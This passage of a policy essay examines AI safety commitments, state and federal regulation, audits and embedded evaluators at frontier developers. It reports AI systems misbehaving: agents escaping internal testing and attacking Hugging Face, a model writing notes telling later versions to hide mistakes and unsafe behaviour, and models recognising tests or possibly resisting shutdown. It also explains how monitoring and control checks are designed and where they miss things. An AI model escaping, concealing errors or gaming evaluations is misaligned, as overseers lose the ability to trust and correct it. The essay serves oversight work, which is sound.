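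Consumer law might indirectly help enforce the promise. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had examined its safeguards when no one had, a state could sue over the false statement. The state would have a much weaker case against a signatory that said nothing more about auditors.

### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has also tried to limit what the states can require. In December 2025 an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House published a proposal for a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could displace a conflicting state law. As Broadband Breakfast points out in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends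 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of these is a statute. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but that July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

State laws on frontier AI therefore remain in force, but federal opposition can stop new ones. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the senate then did not pass it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

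A draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have gone further by overriding state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In response, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter of protest. The version introduced in July barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It left laws of general application in place, so it would probably not have prevented a suit like California's.

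On 19 November Trahan published a summary that turns this ban into a minimum standard. State laws that protect people better than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Somebody would also have to decide which laws protect people better, since a state might require audits of more companies than the federal law does but give its auditors easier questions to answer.

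### Conflicting state rules

Matt Schruers, head of the technology association CCIA, wants one national standard. In a debate that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would be especially costly for smaller businesses. He gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do so.

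Schruers's example is a real difficulty, but it concerns online safety. The laws on frontier models are more alike. California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require a published framework, and Utah's bill used the same threshold. Larkfield could probably write one framework for all of them, though it might have to report the same incident to several offices on different deadlines. The smaller businesses Schruers worries about would mostly fall below the size limits.

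Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, replied that Congress could adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But he opposed a three-year freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

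A single federal audit would be better than fifty separate ones if it were at least as demanding as the best state law. Until Congress requires such an audit, removing the state rules would reduce developers' duties without giving the public uniform protection instead.

### Standards that go out of date

A law that prescribed a particular biology test could soon be useless, and the legislature might take years to replace it.

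The newer laws mostly avoid this. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to judge a developer's framework instead of writing detailed technical standards into the statute. The EU similarly puts general duties in its AI Act and the details in a code that is easier to revise.

The law still has to include some numbers. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss it. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the limits on revenue and spending that decide which developers count as large, with a review at least every two years. Raising the limits would help if they caught too many harmless companies, but not if a small company trained a dangerous model.

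The objection is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but not to let a developer refuse entry to the people who would choose the tests.

### Box-ticking

A legally required audit can become a check of paperwork. Larkfield's staff might spend weeks preparing documents for an auditor who would only confirm that each required one existed and was signed. The company would pass even if nobody had tested the filter in Spanish.

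This is a serious problem for laws that require checks only on whether a developer followed its own framework. An adequacy review, or an examination of the model under the Commission's powers, assesses the danger more directly.

A drawback of more demanding reviews is that the reviewer needs wide discretion and the developer may wait a long time for a verdict. Amuse on X compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and engineers never learn why a design failed. The shortage of inspectors would then have the same effect as a ban.

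The same commentary acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. Only very large developers would need a licensed organisation, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would examine the market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. One of the bill's supporters, quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". So few companies might need only a few reviewers, but if there were just two or three, losing one could delay every major release.

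### Weaker promises

Once a promise can lead to a fine, lawyers have a reason to weaken it. In its framework, Larkfield promises a retest "every six months". After a $1 million fine for a late test, its lawyers might change the wording to "periodically, where appropriate". The company would then be much less likely to break its framework, but its models would be no safer.

This objection to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 is the hardest to answer, because all three enforce commitments that the developer writes. A company that feared being sued over its public statements might also publish less about its tests, leaving outsiders with even less to check.

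Legislators can partly remedy this by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects and making companies explain any changes. SB 53 does both. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Larkfield could still switch to "periodically", but it would have to justify the change publicly.

The other remedy is to judge developers by a standard they do not write. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verification organisation could tell a very large developer that "periodically" was not enough to keep the risk acceptably low, even if the company kept its promise. The developer would then gain little by weakening that promise. But somebody has to define an acceptable level of risk, and there is still no agreed way to measure whether a developer has reached it.

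## Do developers keep their commitments, and are the commitments worth checking?

The case for outside reviewers is stronger if developers often break their promises, or if the promises are too weak to prevent harm. If developers reliably kept promises that were good enough, reviewers would mostly confirm what the public had already heard. Several groups have tried to find out which is true by scoring developers based on published documents.

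### The White House and Seoul promises

In the most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations and whether it has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its models' weights. They answered the questions from material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

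The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

These figures measure public disclosure, so they don't show what share of its promises each company kept. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero on security, and it might have a good reason not to publish, since describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, which may mean that they behave better or only that they publish more.

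Some of the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them had no model that produced either. Companies also got credit for any constructive step, even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

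The Seoul promise is easier to judge, because publication was part of it. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the companies promised to produce safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Six of them, including Mistral, still had not published one many months after that deadline, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the existing frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the nonprofit SaferAI.

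A watchdog group, the Midas Project (2025), applied a stricter test to the sixteen original signatories. It reported in February 2025 that most of them, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. METR listed a framework from Meta and a draft from xAI at about that time, so the complaint against those two was about content. Judging whether a framework contains everything it should is partly a matter of opinion, unlike checking whether a company has published one.

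### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades how safely companies behave, whether or not they promised to. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

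The institute cannot verify companies' official statements and has to assume they are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It did not grade the protection of model weights because companies rarely publish enough about it. This lack of disclosure may be getting worse. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. When developers publish less, their scores can fall even if their conduct has not changed, and outsiders are more likely to miss a real decline in conduct.

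The index uses news reports and lawsuits as well as what companies choose to publish. Based on those reports and lawsuits, the institute's reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not always treated employees who raised concerns as their policies promised. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Such cases are a reason not to grade a company by its policies alone, though they do not show how often employees raise concerns without trouble.

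### Three disputed cases

In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, and Stelling and colleagues cite the release as an example of a developer not following through. The framework was still a draft at the time, so xAI could argue that it was not yet binding.

The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. A month after releasing Grok 4, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds, so a reviewer checking in September whether the model had crossed them would have found that they no longer applied.

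The second dispute, about the meaning of a sentence, concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for one of its launches, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

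Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI had announced other protections, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. These seem aimed mainly at people who would misuse the model. But OpenAI's main answer was that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company had said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

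OpenAI may well have intended this meaning all along. But it published the explanation alongside the model whose release depended on it, and an outsider cannot tell whether staff had read the sentence that way six months earlier. Even under OpenAI's reading, somebody has to establish how long the model can work alone. The answer could have legal consequences under SB 53. A company could avoid such disputes by asking an outsider to settle the meaning of unclear clauses before a model is ready for release.

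The third case is about timing. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development for models that reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that it "looks awfully like" the model involved had met the criteria for that level. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. OpenAI did not announce that any model had reached the Critical level until Astra in September.

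Calvin and Johnson based their judgment on what the agents had done, while OpenAI also had its own tests and records. Some delay is reasonable, because one successful attack does not show how reliably a model can repeat it. But the duty to add safeguards begins only when the company decides that the model has reached the threshold, so a slow decision postpones the duty. To judge whether OpenAI was late, a reviewer would need to know what evidence the staff had in July and who had seen it.

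Of the three cases, only Grok 4 comes close to a clear breach. Each became public because outsiders could see that a document was missing, that OpenAI had announced a classification, or that a victim had reported an attack. If a developer had skipped a test or failed to secure its model weights, outsiders would probably not have known, so the number of known disputes is a poor guide to how often developers break their commitments.

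### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

A developer that expects to miss a commitment can also rewrite it. Anthropic did this most conspicuously in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to put those safeguards in place, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

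Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no unconditional duty to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It commits to staying in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

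If a new model could help a well-funded team design a biological weapon, and Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough to prevent it, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic may continue once it has extended its existing protections to more uses of the model and published its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause would not make the world safe. It said that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

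The argument is serious, since a pause at Anthropic would not secure a rival's model. But every developer can make the same argument. If each of five companies will add a safeguard only when the other four do, all five can go without it and still keep their promises. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw similar conditions in other developers' frameworks and feared a race to the bottom. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

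Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Stelling and colleagues quote a related clause from the policy's previous version, in which Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. But Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

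Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, as the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic is right that its policy allowed the change. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and a company that can withdraw the promise then has told the public only what it currently intends to do. A compliance reviewer could have passed Anthropic both the day before the rewrite and the day after, even though the rewrite dropped the company's best-known commitment.

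The rewrite also added more outside scrutiny. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to have at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party" review its risk reports. The company also thinks it would probably be best for the industry if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic has therefore promised more outside review of its reasons for continuing, while promising less about when it will stop. Outside criticism might embarrass the company, but its executives would still decide whether to continue.

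### Small changes in wording

Most revisions attract less attention. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found several places where the later version committed the company to less. The table lists three of their examples, then two changes Anthropic made between February and July 2026.

| Commitment | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
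| xAI: telling law enforcement about a serious threat | Notify "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind: revising its argument that a model is safe | The argument "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for speeding up AI research | For example, twice the rate of 2020–2024 | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Anthropic: threshold for new biological weapons | The model significantly helps a team cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19 | The model can replace scarce experts, and the harm is at least comparable to that of COVID-19 |
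| Anthropic: threshold for automating AI research | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause |

The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind plainly loosen the commitments, but Anthropic's are harder to judge. Its biological threshold now requires that a model be able to replace an expert rather than significantly help a team, which is a higher bar, but the level of harm is lower than before. A model might therefore cross either the old or the new threshold without crossing the other.

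The threshold for automating research also determines which models Anthropic treats as highly capable for outside review. In the later text, Anthropic measures a doubling against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. If that was faster than the average for 2018–2024, progress would have to speed up more than under the earlier text to count. But the later text also adds a second way to reach the threshold, so it is hard to say whether outside review would begin earlier or later.

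Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, whereas Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length. They caution that a company can simplify its public text while improving what it does in private. Some original promises may also have been badly designed. A dated list of changes, with a reason for each, would help outsiders tell whether a change fixes a flawed commitment or weakens a sound one, particularly if companies also disclosed whether any current model was close to the relevant threshold.

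### Are the frameworks good enough?

Stelling and colleagues judged whether the frameworks were adequate by scoring all twelve on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four groups of equal weight: how a developer identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework scored zero on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100 per cent on one it addressed thoroughly, with tentative wording ("we may consider") scoring lower than a firm commitment ("we will").

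The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic's score is for the version before the February rewrite. The table compares the results for five leading developers with their scores from Wang and colleagues and the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave their frameworks.

| Developer | Evidence of meeting White House commitments | Framework, scored by SaferAI | Framework, graded by the Future of Life Institute |
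|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (for Google) | 20% | C |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | D |

OpenAI could therefore show that it had kept most of its promises to the White House, while its framework met only a third of SaferAI's standard. The two results are compatible because a company can score well on the first measure by keeping modest promises.

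The SaferAI scores don't measure danger. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether it would work, so a developer could get credit for setting a threshold that was too high. They also chose a demanding standard, from industries that have had decades to develop theirs. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent.

A developer that copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. On the criteria for who makes and checks decisions, it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Companies in other industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so developers could adopt these without waiting for new research. On the criteria for acceptable risk, it would score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to set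 acceptable levels of risk for AI well. Karnofsky's argument that the science is immature is therefore a fair defence of the weak provisions on acceptable risk, but a poor defence of the weak provisions on who makes and checks decisions.

Many of the commitments are too vague to verify. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable". If xAI left a dangerous system running, it could say that it had only written "may", or that it thought the risk justifiable. Meta promised to reduce risks to "moderate levels" without defining moderate. Several developers set thresholds at "meaningful uplift" (help to an attacker) without explaining how much help was meaningful. None of the twelve set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past a filter. For the same reason,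 Larkfield's reviewers could not decide whether its filter passed.

A precise threshold can also leave a gap. Meta's threshold applies only when a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous attack. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could say that its own model did not uniquely enable an attack.

Some of the frameworks' promises are specific enough for a reviewer to check against dates and records. Naver promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and G42 promises an outside audit every year. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself includes a measurable rate of progress, one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. These commitments are worth checking now, but an adequacy review would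 be more useful for the vaguer ones.

### Telling rare lapses from a general pattern

The evidence does not justify trusting developers to keep their commitments without checks, but it also does not show that they routinely break them. The clearest failures involve publishing documents, which is also what outsiders can most easily see. The evidence that the commitments themselves are inadequate is stronger, because anyone can read them.

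To estimate how often developers break their commitments, reviewers would need to count the commitments kept as well as those broken. They could list every commitment by any developer that fell due in a given year, including spoken ones such as Sam Altman's September 2026 pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. They would then examine the records for a random sample of these commitments. If developers broke 5 per cent of their commitments, a sample of 60 would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of containing no breaches. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that breaches were rare, while finding nine would suggest a wider problem. Reviewers would have to keep a separate count of commitments too vague to judge, or developers could improve their results by writing vaguer ones.

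The timing of the breaches would help to explain them. If missed tests were spread evenly over the year, disorganisation would be a likely cause, but if most came in the fortnight before a launch, commercial pressure would be more likely. To judge why a developer rewrote a commitment, reviewers could compare the dates of internal drafts with the dates of test results. A developer that raised a threshold before testing a model may have learned something about the risk, but one that raised it after learning that the model would cross the old threshold would have more to explain. It would also matter whether the developer had found and corrected its lapses before the review.

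California's suit against OpenAI may reveal some records of this kind, but only from one company, which the state sued because something had gone wrong. A fair sample would have to include developers that nobody suspects. The results should also report which developers refused to open their records, since leaving them out could make the industry look more reliable than it is.

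## How much must outside reviewers see, and can they see it safely?

A reviewer may find no broken commitments because the developer was careful or because she read too few records. How reassuring her report should be depends on how many records she read and who picked them.

Suppose Larkfield adds a rule on internal use: staff must get the safety team's approval before they let an unreleased model work unsupervised. Over a year they make 200 decisions of this kind, and in 4 of them they skip the approval. A reviewer picks 20 of the 200 files at random. She misses the problem only if all four breaches are among the 180 files she leaves unread. The chance that one particular breach is among them is 180 in 200. If it is, the chance that the next one is too is 179 in 199, and so on:

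180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 ≈ 0.65

So she has about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. If she reads 100 files, her chance of missing all four is much smaller:

100/200 × 99/199 × 98/198 × 97/197 ≈ 0.06

She then finds at least one breach about 94 per cent of the time.

Suppose someone thought, before the review, that there was a 10 per cent chance of four such breaches at Larkfield and a 90 per cent chance of none. Among 1,000 companies like Larkfield, 100 would then have four breaches each and 900 would have none. A reviewer who reads 20 files at each company will give a clean report to all 900 companies without breaches and to about 65 of the others. About 65 of those 965 or so clean reports are mistaken, so a clean report should lower the person's estimate of the chance of breaches from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the reviewer reads 100 files at each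 company, only about 6 of about 906 clean reports are mistaken, and the estimate should fall to about 0.7 per cent.

| Files read, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one of four breaches | Suspicion after a clean report, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 7% |
| 50 | 69% | 3% |
| 100 | 94% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% |

The most important assumption is that Larkfield does not choose the files. If it picks 100 clean ones, the reviewer will find nothing whether or not there are breaches, so the suspicion should stay at 10 per cent. The list of 200 must also be complete, because she cannot sample a decision that nobody recorded.

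The calculation also assumes that she recognises every breach she reads. For example, a file may contain an approval from someone who had no authority to give it, and an outsider might not know that. If she recognises only half of the breaches she reads, reading 100 files gives her a 68 per cent chance of finding one, and a clean report lowers the suspicion only to about 3 per cent. She would do better if she could ask staff what the files mean.

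Rare breaches are harder to find. If there were four breaches among 2,000 decisions instead of 200, a reviewer who read 100 files at random would find at least one only about 19 per cent of the time. An employee who told her to look at the week before the launch could save her from reading hundreds of files.

### What tests of the finished model miss

Until recently, most outside reviewers had no internal files to sample. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it query the final model and a version without guardrails through an interface, and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. This access was generous for testing what the model could do, but much less useful for finding out how OpenAI's own staff used and supervised the model.

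Developers usually invited outsiders after training, shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Specialists consider this too late, because a model can start to misbehave during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an example OpenAI published, in which GPT-5.6 Sol started to write notes during its training that told later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who receives only the finished model has no record of such an episode.

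Outsiders may also need training records to interpret a good score. John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, gave the example of a test that measures whether a model resists shutdown. The model may pass because it accepts shutdown, or because the developer trained it to do well on that test. According to TecnoAndroid, Steidley argues that outsiders cannot tell which reason applies without data that companies are reluctant to show.

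Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good score harder to trust. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

Developers also use models internally before anyone else can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, points out that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical tasks and parts of their own AI research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during internal testing. Many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the attack. That is plausible but unproven, since the outsiders would have had to look at the right test environment in the right weeks.

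Testing the model also cannot show whether a company follows its own procedures. At Larkfield, even a perfect evaluation of the model would not reveal the four missing approvals, or whether anyone reads the warnings from the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. But it argues that understanding how models come to scheme, or secretly work against their developers, takes different skills from building models, and that an outside team could gather those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if such reviews become normal, since a single cooperative developer would not give the team enough to compare.

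### Designing an embedded assessment

Reviewers who work inside a developer can examine what outside testers miss. Onsite inspection is common in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing, but AI developers had barely tried it before 2026. That March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack.

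Limited access hampered the investigators on the second visit, because they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
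|---|---|---|
| What do reviewers examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, the model's alignment | At least these three, and other areas as the practice develops |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
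| When do assessments happen? | When the developer likes, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
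| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person, a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government | The senior employee, then the oversight body, and in future a government if those fail |

To review monitoring at Larkfield, a reviewer might start by instructing an internal agent to copy a file it has no reason to touch. She would then check whether the monitoring software raises a warning, how long the warning goes unread, and how the person who reads it responds. To review the limits on agents, she would try to make one reach the internet from a closed test environment. To review alignment, she would look for deception or cheating in versions of the model saved at different points in training.

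"On a par with employees" needs a definition, because a recruiter and a safety researcher at the same company see very different things. Charnock and colleagues mean the staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers. Reviewers should get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give them. This puts the burden of explanation on the developer, which knows what its files contain, rather than on a reviewer, who often can't explain why she needs a document she has never seen.

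The recommendation that reviewers stay continuously is sensible but would need a lot of people. Reviewers who leave cannot tell whether a repair worked or whether a new model needs different safeguards, and the developer's staff can prepare for a visit with a known date. But permanent teams of six at all twelve developers with safety frameworks would employ 72 of the few hundred people Brundage and colleagues counted in the whole field. Where a permanent team is impossible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with follow-up after incidents, as a temporary measure.

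They also want the developer to respond in writing, publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and report its progress later. Otherwise, readers of a quarterly report could see the same weakness in every issue without learning whether anyone planned to fix it.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising that independent evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Later that month Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord, in which they promised to use outside auditors.

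The pledges left the difficult terms open, and publication was among the hardest. Both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open.

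### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it would help malicious people, and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. Apollo published its terms in some detail, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

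| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Amodei's pledge was for an ongoing arrangement | Four months |
| Open to them | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to four agreed claims |
| Closed to them | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
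| Staff they may talk to | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
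| If they disagree | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified, without revealing the content | Apollo may explain how a redaction or a refusal to confirm limits its conclusions |

Both companies accept that reviewers may publish unwelcome conclusions. They differ more on where reviewers can look. METR can follow a question from one part of Anthropic to another, except into the closed categories. Apollo's access covers agreed claims and particular models and periods, so its findings will apply only to those. If Larkfield let reviewers examine only files from January to June, and staff skipped the four approvals in September, a reviewer who read every permitted file would not find out.

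Apollo's four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use raises the sampling problem, because Apollo could report no attempts after searching most of the logs or only a small part selected by OpenAI. Apollo plans to publish its methods and limitations, and the sample's size and how it was chosen would be among the most useful details to include.

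Of the other three organisations working with OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. METR will set its own priorities within that run, and has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It will also publish findings, but its role is closer to technical help than to a public check.

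Even among Anthropic's evaluators, METR's terms are unusual. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-level access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so for now the public has weaker assurance about one of the most serious dangers. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

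Six people are also very few for a company of this size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that a team of six would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared METR to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined process. He is right that six people will leave much unread, but they can choose where to look, and a search that starts from a warning sign finds more than a random one. Their report should describe how they searched, because readers can't apply the sampling calculation to files that weren't chosen at random.

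### Whom reviewers may talk to

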